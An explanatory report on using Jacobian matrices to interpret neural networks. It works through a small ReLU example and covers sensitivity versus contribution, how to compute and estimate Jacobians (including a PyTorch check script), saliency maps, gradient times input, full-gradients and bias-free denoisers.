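# Interpreting Black-Box Models with Jacobian Matrices, and Why the Jacobian Varies from Sample to Sample

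## What does a Jacobian say about a model?

The Jacobian matrix of a function is a table of slopes, with one row for each output and one column for each input. Each cell holds the rate at which that output changes as that input changes. A trained neural network is a function from numbers to numbers, so it has a Jacobian, and researchers use it to explain models whose workings are too complicated to follow. The main difficulty is that a nonlinear model generally has a different Jacobian at each input, so slopes that describe a medical model exactly for one patient may be wrong for the next.

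### From coefficients to slopes

In a linear regression that predicts y = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, raising x₁ by one unit while holding x₂ fixed changes the prediction by b₁, whatever values the two inputs started from. *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2022) treats these coefficients as the ideal interpretable effect, because a single number describes the effect of an input across the whole input space.

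Even in logistic regression, the standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, the effect of an input on the prediction varies from person to person. The model computes a linear score and converts it into a probability p between 0 and 1. The raw score that a classifier converts into a probability is called a logit. Suppose each unit of x₁ adds 1 to the logit. The slope of the probability with respect to x₁ is then p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a person at even odds and about 0.01 for a person at 99%. The coefficient is the same for both people, but a small change in x₁ changes the predicted risk about 25 times less for the second.

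In a nonlinear model, the partial derivative replaces the coefficient as the measure of an input's effect. If we add a small amount h to x₁ and hold every other input fixed, the partial derivative of f with respect to x₁ is the change in f divided by h, in the limit as h shrinks to zero. Statisticians call this quantity a marginal effect, and *NIMO* (2025) points out that in a nonlinear model it also depends on the values of the other inputs.

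The gradient of an output is the ordered list of its partial derivatives. *Estimating the Jacobian matrix of an unknown multivariate function from sample values* (Latrémolière, Narayanappa and Vojtěchovský, 2022) defines the Jacobian J as the matrix whose rows are the gradients of the outputs. For a linear model f(x) = Ax, J is A at every x. For a nonlinear model, J varies with x and is written J(x), and its value at one data point is called the per-sample or local Jacobian.

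The Jacobian matters because it gives the best linear stand-in for the model near x. For a small step d away from x,

f(x + d) = f(x) + J(x)d + error,

where the error shrinks faster than the step does: the size of the error divided by the size of d goes to zero as d goes to zero. This condition sets no limit on the error at any particular finite distance.

### One small network with four Jacobians

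Neural networks compute in layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of its inputs and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function. In small examples, this function is most often the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which returns its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Its slope is therefore 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones.

The following network has two inputs, two ReLU units and one output:

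f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

When active, the first unit has slopes (1, 1) with respect to the two inputs, and the second has slopes (1, −1). An inactive unit has slopes (0, 0). The Jacobian at a point is the sum of the units' slopes there.

| Point | x₁ + x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | f | Jacobian | Local effect of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (2, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | (2, 0) | none |
| B = (1, 2) | 3 | −1 | 3 | (1, 1) | positive |
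| C = (1, −2) | −1 | 3 | 3 | (1, −1) | negative |
| D = (−2, 1) | −1 | −3 | 0 | (0, 0) | none |

All four answers about x₂ are correct, but the two zeros have different causes. At A, both units respond to x₂ in opposite directions, and their responses cancel. At D, both units are off, so neither responds to either input.

The linear approximation is exact near A. For a step to (2.1, 1.3), the Jacobian predicts a rise of 2 × 0.1 + 0 × 0.3 = 0.2, which matches the actual change in output. Raising x₂ by 2 instead moves the input to (2, 3). The Jacobian predicts no change, but the output rises from 4 to 5 because the second unit switches off along the way and stops cancelling the first unit's increase.

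Scholbeck and colleagues object to derivatives because people read them as the effect of a sizeable change, over which the tangent may differ greatly from the function. They recommend the forward difference, which is the prediction after a stated change minus the prediction before it. At A, with a step of 2 in x₂, the forward difference is 1, which is correct. They acknowledge that it doesn't show the shape of the function in between. Here the output stays flat for the first half of the step and rises only in the second.

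The slope can also change sign in models trained on real data. Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz (2022), who present the *NeuralSens* software package for computing these slopes, trained a small network to predict daily electricity demand in Madrid from the temperature and the type of day. The slope of demand with respect to temperature was negative in cold weather, when a warmer day means less heating, and positive in hot weather, when it means more air conditioning. A single coefficient for temperature would have been wrong for one season or the other.

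### How large is a Jacobian?

A Jacobian for a real model may have millions of entries, so researchers often reduce it to a few numbers. One of these is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Novak, Bahri and colleagues, 2018) shows that when independent Gaussian noise with a small variance ε is added to each input, the expected squared change in the output is approximately ε times the squared Frobenius norm. The norm therefore measures average sensitivity over all directions of change in the input.

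In the example network, the norm is 2 at A, about 1.41 at both B and C, and 0 at D. Squaring removes the signs, so the norm does not distinguish B from C, even though x₂ has the opposite effect at B from the one it has at C.

Singular values keep more of the detail. The Jacobian maps all steps of length 1 from a point onto an ellipse (or its higher-dimensional equivalent), and the singular values are the half-lengths of the ellipse's axes. The largest singular value is the most that the Jacobian stretches any unit step. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition to study language models.

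With a single output, the Jacobian has one singular value, which equals the length of the gradient. Treating the network's two ReLU units as separate outputs gives two singular values. At A the Jacobian has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and both singular values are √2, so a step in any direction becomes 1.41 times as long. At B the second unit is off, the rows are (1, 1) and (0, 0), and the singular values are √2 and 0. A step along (1, 1) still becomes 1.41 times as long, but a step along (1, −1) changes neither unit. The greatest stretch is the same at both points, but the Frobenius norm differs because its square is the sum of the squared singular values, which is 4 at A and 2 at B.

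### Sensitivity, contribution and importance

A Jacobian directly measures only one sense in which an input can matter to a model. This is sensitivity, or how a small change from the current input affects the output. An input can also matter through its contribution, which is how much of the current output comes from it, or through its importance, which concerns a whole population of cases rather than a single one.

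The input a model is most sensitive to may not be the one that contributes most to its output, even when the model is linear. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. Because the model is linear, its Jacobian, [1.05, 10], is constant and describes it exactly. An extra dollar adds more to C in the second investment. But if the person has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first supplies $105,000 of the final $115,000 and the second supplies $10,000.

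The contributions there are slopes multiplied by input values, a method called gradient times input. For the example network at C = (1, −2), the contributions are 1 × 1 = 1 for x₁ and (−1) × (−2) = 2 for x₂, which add up to the output of 3. So x₂ has a positive contribution but a negative slope at the same point. Someone who increases x₂ slightly because its contribution is positive, hoping to raise the output, will lower it instead. *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product* (2026) makes a similar point with a linear model in which both inputs contribute +1. Moving the inputs in the direction of those contributions, (1, 1), leaves the prediction unchanged.

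Contributions also depend on where an input's scale puts zero, while slopes depend on the size of its unit. A contribution is measured from a state that counts as "nothing there", and gradient times input takes that state to be zero. If the Madrid network received temperature in kelvin instead of degrees Celsius, with its constants adjusted to give identical forecasts, the slope per degree would not change, but on a 10-degree day it would be multiplied by 283 instead of 10. Switching an input from metres to centimetres divides its slope by 100 but leaves slope times value unchanged. Pizarroso and colleagues therefore advise users to normalise inputs before comparing slopes.

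Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, tested how much the distinction between sensitivity and contribution matters in a network that forecasts the Lorenz-63 system, three equations known for their chaotic behaviour. They computed sensitivities and several kinds of contribution score at 500 points, for every pairing of input and output. The correlation between the sensitivities and the scores of the gradient-times-input family lay between −0.08 and 0.02, so a person who took one quantity for the other on this system would have learned almost nothing about the direction of an input's influence. When they compared only magnitudes, the correlation rose to at most 0.35.

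The confusion is common with images, where gradients often appear as heatmaps over the pixels. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) gives the example of a car detector, whose gradient shows what would make the image more or less like a car, whereas most viewers want to know what makes it a car. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) also classes plain gradients as unsuitable for measuring an input's individual effect on a prediction. In its regression test, an input with a simple linear effect scored about one in every case, regardless of the input's value.

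An input's importance depends on the population. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) describes importance as a ranking of inputs by their relevance to a model's predictions over a dataset, and *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020) defines it as the predictive power that an input supplies. A popular test shuffles one input's values among the cases and measures how much worse the predictions get. In a dataset containing only B and C, shuffling x₂ swaps 2 and −2. The output is 3 either way, so the test gives x₂ an importance of zero, even though the slope with respect to x₂ is 1 at one point and −1 at the other. With a third case at (1, 0), where the output is 2, shuffling x₂ does change predictions.

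Researchers can also calculate an importance score from the slopes. Pizarroso and colleagues trained a network on simulated data in which the output was x₁² − 0.5x₂ plus noise, with an irrelevant third input. The slopes for x₁ had a mean of −0.005 and a standard deviation of 1.95, because x₁² falls as x₁ increases towards zero and rises after that. x₁ therefore looks irrelevant if judged by the mean alone. To avoid this, they square the slopes, average them and take the square root, which gives 1.94 for x₁, 0.49 for x₂ and 0.03 for the irrelevant input.

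### Jacobians inside a language model

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Tokens are discrete and can't be changed by a small amount, so the Jacobian's input usually has to be something else. In a transformer, the standard design for such models, each token position has a long vector called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Anthropic's 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses this vector at an intermediate layer as the input and the same kind of vector at the last layer as the output. The Jacobian between them gives the first-order effect of a small change in the intermediate vector on the final one.

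After the last layer, a fixed matrix (the unembedding) converts the residual stream into logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the total. An analyst has to choose between the Jacobian of the logits and that of the probabilities, because the slopes can differ greatly. The slope of a token's probability with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), as in logistic regression, so when a model is almost certain of its next token, its probabilities barely change even where its logits change steeply. Novak and colleagues, who studied image classifiers, used the Jacobian of the probabilities after finding that the Jacobian of the logits predicted test performance less well.

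### What "black box" means here

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) uses "black box" for a function that is too complicated for any human to understand or one that its owner keeps secret. This report uses the term in the first sense, but people who audit AI systems also use it for a level of access. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), an auditor with black-box access can only submit inputs and see outputs, while an auditor with white-box access also has the model's weights and gradients.

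A network can therefore be a black box even to someone who can inspect its weights. Its owner can compute the exact Jacobian by automatic differentiation, which applies the rules of calculus to each operation in the program, without knowing what any unit in the network does. Moon (2025), in *From Black-Box to White-Box*, calls a network's linearisation around one input a "local white-box approximation" and proposes repeating the analysis at other inputs to see how the mechanism changes. Someone without access to the weights can estimate the Jacobian by changing the inputs slightly and recording how the outputs change. Latrémolière and colleagues instead train a second network to estimate the Jacobian of an unknown function from a fixed collection of input-output pairs.

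A model's Jacobian, however it is computed, describes the model, and the process that the model imitates may have different slopes. Latrémolière and colleagues illustrate this with sine waves that decrease in amplitude as they increase in frequency. The function 0.01 sin(1000x) stays within 0.01 of zero, but its slope reaches 10. Even a model that predicts accurately can have the wrong slopes. The Lorenz-63 network explained 99.99% of the variance in its test data, but when Higgs and colleagues derived the true slopes from the equations, they found that the network's sensitivities could be furthest from the true values where its forecasts were best.

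## How is the Jacobian of a trained network computed?

A network is a chain of simple operations, so its Jacobian is a product of simple matrices, one or two per layer. Software usually multiplies a vector by each matrix in turn instead of multiplying the matrices together. The computation needed for a Jacobian depends mainly on how many vectors the software has to process this way.

### The product of weights and slopes

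Layer k of a standard network takes the previous layer's values h, computes the weighted sums z = W_k h + b_k, and applies an activation function, such as the ReLU, to each sum. Suppose h changes by a small amount d. The sums change by W_k d, and the constants b_k drop out. Each unit then multiplies its change by the slope of the activation function at its own current sum. If we put these slopes on the diagonal of a matrix D_k, with zeros elsewhere, the layer turns the change d into D_k W_k d, which becomes the change in the next layer's input. For a network with L layers and no activation function on the last one,

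J = W_L D_(L−1) W_(L−1) … D₁ W₁.

The first layer appears on the right because it is applied first. The weights W are the same for every input, so only the slopes in the D matrices can differ between samples.

In the example network, W₁ has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and W₂ is the single row (1, 1). At B = (1, 2), the weighted sums are 3 and −1, so the ReLU slopes are 1 and 0. Multiplying W₂ by D₁ gives (1, 0), and multiplying that by W₁ gives (1, 1). This is the same Jacobian found earlier by adding up the active units.

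Smooth activation functions have fractional slopes. Moon works through a network with one input and two hidden layers of two units each. At an input of 0.5, the outputs of the two first-layer units change by 0.740 and −0.238 per unit of input. The first unit of the second layer has weights 0.8 and −0.4, so its weighted sum changes by 0.8 × 0.740 + 0.4 × 0.238 = 0.687. The slope of its activation function is about 0.676 there, so its output changes by 0.687 × 0.676 = 0.464 per unit of input.

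### Forward and reverse mode

Automatic differentiation can work through the product from either end. Forward mode starts at the input with a direction of change v and computes Jv, a Jacobian-vector product. At B, v = (0, 1) represents a change in x₂ alone. The weighted sums change by 1 and −1, multiplying by the slopes gives 1 and 0, and the output changes by 1. This is the second column of the Jacobian, and computing the first column requires another pass.

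Reverse mode starts at the output with a vector u, with one weight per output, and computes the vector-Jacobian product uᵀJ. At B there is one output, so u = 1. Multiplying by W₂ gives (1, 1), multiplying by the slopes gives (1, 0), and multiplying by W₁ gives (1, 1). One backward pass finds the slopes for both inputs, and one would still be enough if there were a million.

Forward mode builds a Jacobian one column (input) at a time, and reverse mode builds it one row (output) at a time. Forward mode takes less computation when a model has fewer inputs than outputs, and reverse mode takes less when it has more. For an image classifier with 150,528 pixel values and 1,000 classes, the full Jacobian takes 1,000 reverse-mode passes or 150,528 forward-mode passes.

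According to the documentation of JAX, a Python library for differentiating numerical programs, computing one product in either mode takes about three times as much arithmetic as running the function. The two modes differ more in memory use. Forward mode computes its changes alongside the ordinary values and can discard them as it goes, whereas reverse mode has to keep every layer's intermediate values until the backward pass reaches them.

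Software can also process many vectors at once. In a small example in the JAX documentation, 128 backward products took 70.5 milliseconds one after another and 3.46 milliseconds as a batch. Batching uses the hardware better but doesn't reduce the amount of arithmetic.

### What one exact matrix costs in a language model

In a language model whose residual stream has 5,120 dimensions, the Jacobian from an intermediate layer to the last layer, at one token position, is a 5,120 × 5,120 matrix. Because the matrix is square, neither forward nor reverse mode has an advantage, and an exact computation takes up to 5,120 backward passes. At a tenth of a second each, they would take about nine minutes. The result has 26.2 million entries, which take up about 105 MB as 32-bit numbers.

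Computation and storage grow quickly when researchers compare inputs. Ostrow and colleagues computed 768 exact Jacobians for each of four language models. At 5,120 dimensions, 768 Jacobians would occupy about 81 GB. A Jacobian lens reads a model's intermediate activations through an average Jacobian. *Lexical Reference Frames* (2026), which proposes another way to read those activations, estimates that fitting the lens takes about P × d backward passes for P prompts and d dimensions. For 1,000 prompts and 5,120 dimensions, that is 5.12 million passes.

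Each backward pass goes through every layer, so it can compute one row of each layer's Jacobian. *JLence*, an independent reimplementation of the Jacobian lens, adds a vector of zeros to the residual stream at every layer and differentiates with respect to all of these vectors at once. On an Apple M3 Max, it computed Jacobians averaged over a small set of texts in about 90 seconds for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 20 minutes for one with 9 billion.

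### Computing only the products a question needs

Many questions don't require the whole Jacobian. To find what would raise the logit of one token, an analyst can set u to that token's row of the unembedding and run a single backward pass. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), which traces a language model's predictions to its input tokens, uses vector-Jacobian products for this reason.

Other questions start from a direction v in the activations and require Jv. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) computes Jv for vectors representing people, countries and other entities by using reverse mode twice. The first backward pass gives Jᵀu, which is linear in u, and differentiating its dot product with v with respect to u gives Jv. This takes a fixed number of passes, however many dimensions the model has. But it requires second derivatives,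 which fast "fused" implementations of attention don't support, so the paper uses a slower one.

Power iteration finds the Jacobian's largest singular value by alternating the two products. We start with a random vector v, compute Jv in forward mode and then JᵀJv in reverse mode, rescale the result to length 1, and repeat. Each round increases the share of the vector that lies in the direction the Jacobian stretches most. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (2026) used ten rounds, and 98.6% of its 1,100 estimates met its convergence test.

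### Random projections

Multiplying the Jacobian J by random vectors v gives estimates of properties of the whole matrix. If the entries of v are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected value of ‖Jv‖² is the squared Frobenius norm of J. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) uses this fact to estimate the norm from a few forward-mode products. At B, Jv is v₁ + v₂, and the expected value of its square is 2, which equals the squared Frobenius norm. A single draw is unreliable because, with Gaussian entries, the standard deviation of that square is 2.8. Averaging 100 draws reduces it to 0.28. Fewer draws are enough when a Jacobian has many singular values of similar size.

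A similar method estimates the Jacobian itself. If u has random entries of +1 and −1, the average of u(uᵀJ) approaches J over many draws. With the two ReLU units at A as separate outputs, J has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). For u = (1, 1), the estimate has rows (2, 0) and (2, 0). For u = (1, −1), it has rows (0, 2) and (0, −2). Both estimates are wrong, but their average is exactly J.

*jspace-lenses*, a collection of ready-made Jacobian lenses, used 32 random projections for a model with 3,584 dimensions and averaged over 1,000 prompts. This cuts the number of backward products per prompt by a factor of 112. If the entries of J are similar in size and each prompt gets fresh projections, the noise in one prompt's estimate is about √112, or 11, times as large as a typical entry. Averaging over 1,000 prompts reduces the noise to about a third of the size of a typical entry. The average can therefore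 be accurate enough to use even though the estimates for individual prompts are not, and the differences between those estimates would be mostly noise.

*RB-LDC* (2026), a paper on compressing the internal representations of image generators, instead estimates the average of JᵀJ over a dataset. This average shows which input directions move the output most across the dataset. The method computes g = Jᵀu for Gaussian vectors u at many samples and averages the products ggᵀ. The paper proves that this estimate is correct on average and suggests checking its accuracy by comparing estimates from separate sets of random vectors.

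### Multiplying the matrices directly

For a small network with many outputs, writing out the product can be faster than making a backward pass for each output. In *Jacobian-Based Interpretation of Nonlinear Neural Encoding Model*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2025) needed Jacobians for 1,000 images to calculate JNE, their score of how much a model's Jacobians vary. Their network predicts the activity of each voxel (a small volume of the brain in a scan) from 768 image features. Reverse mode requires one backward pass per voxel for each image, which they estimated would take several days on their processor.

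Their network has four layers, and skip connections add the input of each middle layer to its output. A middle layer therefore contributes the matrix D_k W_k + I, where I is the identity matrix, and the Jacobian is

J = W₄ (D₃W₃ + I)(D₂W₂ + I) D₁W₁.

Expanding the brackets gives four terms, one for each route through the middle of the network: through both layers, through either one alone, or around both. Gao and colleagues record the activation slopes during an ordinary forward run and put them into this formula. They report that this cut the computation time by more than 99.9%, to 20 to 40 seconds.

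The result is still exact. The comparison was with ordinary backward calls in the deep-learning library PyTorch, and batched calls would probably have narrowed the gap. The formula also has to be derived again for each architecture, which is much harder for a transformer because attention multiplies activations by one another.

### When the model can't be differentiated

An auditor who can only query a model can estimate its slopes by finite differences. The central difference along a direction v is

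Jv ≈ [f(x + εv) − f(x − εv)] / 2ε.

The central difference is more accurate than a one-sided difference because the errors on the two sides partly cancel. For f(x) = x³ at x = 1, where the true slope is 3, a step of 0.1 gives 3.01 with the central difference and 3.31 with the one-sided difference. A full Jacobian takes two queries per input variable, or about 300,000 for the image classifier above.

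The step size ε must be small enough that the function does not curve much or cross a kink within the step. At A, where the slope with respect to x₂ is 0, a step of 2 gives an estimate of 0.25. But if the step is too small, the two outputs are nearly equal, and subtracting them removes most of their accurate digits. On the language model Gemma-2-9b in 32-bit arithmetic, *JLence* measured an error of 0.5% with a step of 0.1, 7% with 0.01 and 33% with 0.001. With 64-bit numbers, *J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found a maximum relative error of 0.00000084 on a smaller model.

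Noise in the outputs causes the same problem. If each output has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, a one-sided difference with a step of 0.01 has an error of about 1.4, enough to hide most of the slopes in the example network.

Sometimes there is no model to query, only a fixed set of past inputs and outputs. For this case, Latrémolière and colleagues train a single network directly on the samples. It takes a point a and returns a matrix Ĵ(a), its estimate of the Jacobian there. For each nearby sample b, training penalises

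‖F(b) − F(a) − Ĵ(a)(b − a)‖² / ‖b − a‖²,

which is the squared error of the linear prediction from a to b, adjusted for the distance between them. Near B, for example, the samples (1.1, 2) and (1, 2.1) both have an output of 3.1, compared with 3 at B, and only the slopes (1, 1) predict both without error. They prove a bound on the error of the estimated Jacobian, but it depends on how well the samples cover the space and how far training reduces the penalty.

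### Choices that change the answer

Two people can differentiate the same model correctly and get different matrices if they choose different outputs, such as logits and probabilities. For a classifier with probability vector p, the Jacobian of the probabilities equals (diag(p) − ppᵀ) times the Jacobian of the logits, where diag(p) is the matrix with p on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

Preprocessing also affects the Jacobian. Programmers often standardise a network's inputs by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose the slope between standardised temperature and standardised demand is 0.6, and the standard deviations are 8 degrees and 40 megawatts. The slope in ordinary units is 0.6 × 40 / 8 = 3 megawatts per degree. If the inputs are combinations of the original features, multiplying the Jacobian by the matrix that formed those combinations gives the slopes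 for the original features. glass-box-umap's *Source code for glass_box_umap.jacobian* includes a function for this.

The same code switches the network to evaluation mode before differentiating. In training mode, dropout turns off a random set of units on each run, so the Jacobian for the same input changes from run to run. Batch normalisation in training mode rescales each sample using the mean and variance of its batch, so a patient's prediction depends on the other patients in the batch. Evaluation mode turns dropout off and uses stored averages for the normalisation.

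A ReLU has no single correct slope at its kink. In the example network, the second unit's weighted sum is exactly zero at (1, 1). PyTorch sets the slope there to 0, which gives a Jacobian of (1, 1). Setting it to 1 would give (2, 0), and central differences give (1.5, 0.5). Exact zeros are rare with continuous data but common with counts, blank pixels and missing values coded as zero.

A standard backward call needs a single number to differentiate, so programmers often add up the outputs first, a mistake that is easy to miss. With the two ReLU units at A as outputs, the call returns the sum of the Jacobian's rows, (2, 0), instead of the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). Adding the Jacobians of samples B and C also gives (2, 0), which hides the effect of x₂ in both. PyTorch's *torch.func Whirlwind Tour* shows how to avoid this by combining `vmap` and `jacrev`. For 64 samples with five inputs and five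 outputs each, they return 64 separate 5 × 5 matrices.

Code can also block derivatives without producing an error. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* removed gradient-stopping instructions from its program, then checked that the outputs stayed the same. Some methods block gradients on purpose, as *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) does to compute what it calls a "detached Jacobian". *JLence* avoids `vmap` and `jacrev` on Apple's graphics processors because they may return zeros without warning.

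### A check to run

Comparing automatic derivatives with finite differences catches many of these errors. PyTorch's *Gradcheck mechanics* (2026) describes a slow check that compares every entry of J and a fast one that compares only the number uᵀJv for random vectors u and v. The program below checks Jv in one random direction at each of the four points in the example network.

```python
import torch
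from torch.func import jacrev, vmap

torch.manual_seed(0)
W1 = torch.tensor([[1., 1.], [1., -1.]], dtype=torch.float64)

def f(x):                          # takes one sample, not a batch
    return torch.relu(W1 @ x).sum().reshape(1)

X = torch.tensor([[2., 1.], [1., 2.], [1., -2.], [-2., 1.]],
                 dtype=torch.float64)
J = vmap(jacrev(f))(X)             # shape: samples, outputs, inputs

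eps = 1e-6
for x, Jx in zip(X, J):
    v = torch.randn_like(x)
    v = v / v.norm()
    numeric = (f(x + eps * v) - f(x - eps * v)) / (2 * eps)
    print(Jx.tolist(), (Jx @ v - numeric).abs().max().item())
```

It should print the Jacobians (2, 0), (1, 1), (1, −1) and (0, 0), each with a difference below 0.00000001. Testing another model requires replacing `f` and `X`, switching the model to evaluation mode and converting it to 64-bit numbers. A model that has to stay in 32-bit needs a larger step. A reply in the PyTorch forum thread *Why is nn.Linear failing gradcheck?* recommends 0.001 or 0.0001, and the Gemma results show that a large language model may need 0.1.

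A large difference at a few points usually means the step crossed a kink, and a smaller step should remove the difference. A large difference at every point suggests blocked gradients, a model still in training mode, or a step too small for the floating-point precision. The check can't detect a wrong choice of output or units, because the finite differences use the same `f`.

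## What can the Jacobian at one input explain?

In some networks, multiplying the Jacobian at one input by that input reproduces the output exactly. The Jacobian then explains the output itself, as well as its response to small changes, because the output splits into one contribution from each part of the input. Language models don't have this property, so researchers have either altered the derivative to make the contributions add up to the output, or kept the true derivative and used it only to measure sensitivity.

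### Explanation vectors and saliency maps

In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009), Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues proposed explaining a single prediction with the gradient of the class probability at that data point, which they called a local explanation vector. Most methods at the time instead ranked the input features once for a whole dataset.

Their largest test used a model that predicts whether a chemical compound causes mutations in DNA from how often each of 142 molecular substructures occurs in the compound. They computed gradients for 4,512 compounds that were not used in training. Chemists already knew that ten of the substructures promote mutations and that five others counteract them. All five protective substructures had mostly negative slopes, and nine of the ten harmful ones had mostly positive slopes. The tenth, aromatic nitrosamine, occurred in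 very few compounds.

The gradients also showed a difference between steroids and other compounds that an average would hide. A substructure called an epoxide usually makes a compound more likely to cause mutations. Among compounds that contained it, its slope was positive in almost all the non-steroids but slightly negative in almost all the steroids. Researchers had described this exception for steroids in 1983, but nobody had programmed it into the model.

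A gradient is uninformative where the probability peaks. Baehrens and colleagues give the example of a cluster of points between two clusters of another class, where a single input determines the class. At the centre of the middle cluster, the slope with respect to that input is zero. They suggest using second derivatives there, which show which input matters but not whether to raise or lower it.

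Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the same idea to a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. They differentiated the score of the predicted class with respect to every pixel, which takes one backward pass, and kept the largest absolute slope among each pixel's colour values. These slopes, displayed as an image, form a saliency map. Its pixels are brightest where a small change would affect the score most.

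They expected those pixels to lie on the object, and tested this by using the maps to draw boxes around objects. The error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner of the same competition. This was a good result for a network that had learned only from class labels, which don't give the objects' locations. But a saliency map may cover only the most distinctive part of an object, so the boxes also depended on a separate program that extended the bright areas to nearby pixels of similar colour. Some later variants also failed basic tests, such as whether the map changes when researchers randomise the model's weights, as it should.

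### Gradient times input

Unlike the slopes in a saliency map, the contributions from gradient times input add up to the output, provided the network uses ReLUs and has no bias terms (the constants b_k added to the weighted sums).

The proof uses the fact that a ReLU multiplies its input by its own slope, 1 or 0. The diagonal matrix D_k, which holds the slopes for layer k, therefore also computes the layer's output: without biases, the layer turns its input h into D_k W_k h. Applying all the layers in order gives

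f(x) = W_L D_(L−1) W_(L−1) … D₁ W₁ x = J(x)x,

because the product of matrices in front of x is the Jacobian.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove the same result from scaling. Multiplying the input of such a network by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number, because no weighted sum changes sign. So f((1 + ε)x) = f(x) + εf(x). For small ε, the Jacobian also gives f((1 + ε)x) = f(x) + εJ(x)x, so f(x) = J(x)x. This equality doesn't hold for a function that scales differently. For example, doubling x multiplies x² by four, and the slope of x² times its input is 2x · x, twice the output.

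The example network, f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), has no biases. At A = (2, 1), the Jacobian is (2, 0), so the contributions are 2 × 2 = 4 and 0 × 1 = 0, which add up to the output, 4. At C, the contributions were 1 and 2, which also add up to the output, 3.

The sum is correct even at a kink. At (1, 1), different conventions for the slope gave the Jacobians (1, 1), (2, 0) and (1.5, 0.5), and all three reproduce the output of 2. But x₂ contributes 1, 0 or 0.5 depending on the convention, so a correct total doesn't guarantee a unique explanation.

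### What bias terms add

Most networks do have biases, and J(x)x then misses part of the output. To account for the rest, Srinivas and Fleuret treat each bias as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1. The enlarged network has no biases, so the result above applies to it:

f(x) = J(x)x + Σ bᵢ ∂f/∂bᵢ.

The input slopes and the bias terms together are called the full-gradients. Suppose we add a bias of −1 to the first unit of the example network. At A, both units stay active and the Jacobian is still (2, 0), so J(x)x is still 4, but the output is now 3. The output's slope with respect to the bias is 1, so the bias contributes 1 × (−1) = −1, which accounts for the difference.

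Sometimes the biases account for the whole output. The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises until x reaches 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2, its slope is zero, so gradient times input attributes nothing to x, and the full-gradient decomposition attributes the whole output to the first constant in the formula. One could reasonably object that the output is 1 because x is large. Other methods capture this by comparing x with a baseline such as 0, but the explanation then depends on the choice of baseline. In practical networks, the stored averages in batch normalisation also act as biases, and Srinivas and Fleuret observed that these are often much larger than the explicit biases.

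They also prove that, in general, no method that gives one score to each input feature can have both of two desirable properties. The first is completeness, which means that the output can be recovered from the scores and the input. The second is that the scores stay the same throughout any region where the network is linear. The two properties conflict because a linear function of D features has D slopes and a constant, and D scores can't encode D + 1 independent numbers.

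Integrated gradients, a popular method that satisfies completeness, can rank features differently at two points with the same slopes. It averages each feature's slope along a straight line from a baseline to the input, then multiplies that average by the feature's change from the baseline. Srinivas and Fleuret apply it to a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when neither feature exceeds 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both do. The slopes are (3, 1) at both (4, 4) and (1.5, 1.5). With a baseline of (0, 0), the scores are (10, 6) at the first point and (2.5, 3.5) at the second, so the higher-ranked feature changes from x₁ to x₂.

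For images, Srinivas and Fleuret combine the input and bias terms into a single map called FullGrad. On a standard image classifier, blacking out the pixels with the lowest FullGrad scores changed the output less than blacking out the pixels ranked lowest by any other method they tested. But to make the map, they take absolute values and rescale each layer's contribution, so the map no longer adds up to the output. A version without absolute values worked better for turning a handwritten 8 into a 3 by deleting pixels, a task that depends on the signs.

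### Reading a denoiser as weighted averages

An image denoiser takes a noisy image and returns an estimate of the clean one. In *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks* (2019), Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues removed every additive constant, or bias, from several denoisers, originally to make them work at unfamiliar noise levels. In the ordinary versions, the part of the output that came from biases was small at the noise levels used in training but grew rapidly beyond them, and performance collapsed. A bias-free network trained on noise with a standard deviation of up to 10, on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, still worked well at 90. *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser* (2026) applies this approach to a more modern architecture.

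Removing the biases also makes the Jacobian easy to interpret. Because f(y) = J(y)y for a noisy image y, row i of the Jacobian lists the weights that turn the noisy pixels into output pixel i. Mohan and colleagues displayed these rows as images and found that the weights in each row summed to 1, although some were negative, so each output pixel was a weighted average of noisy pixels. In smooth areas the average covered a wide neighbourhood, and near an edge it avoided mixing the two sides. The neighbourhoods grew as the noise increased. The classical Wiener filter also averages more widely when there is more noise, but it doesn't adapt its weights to the image's content.

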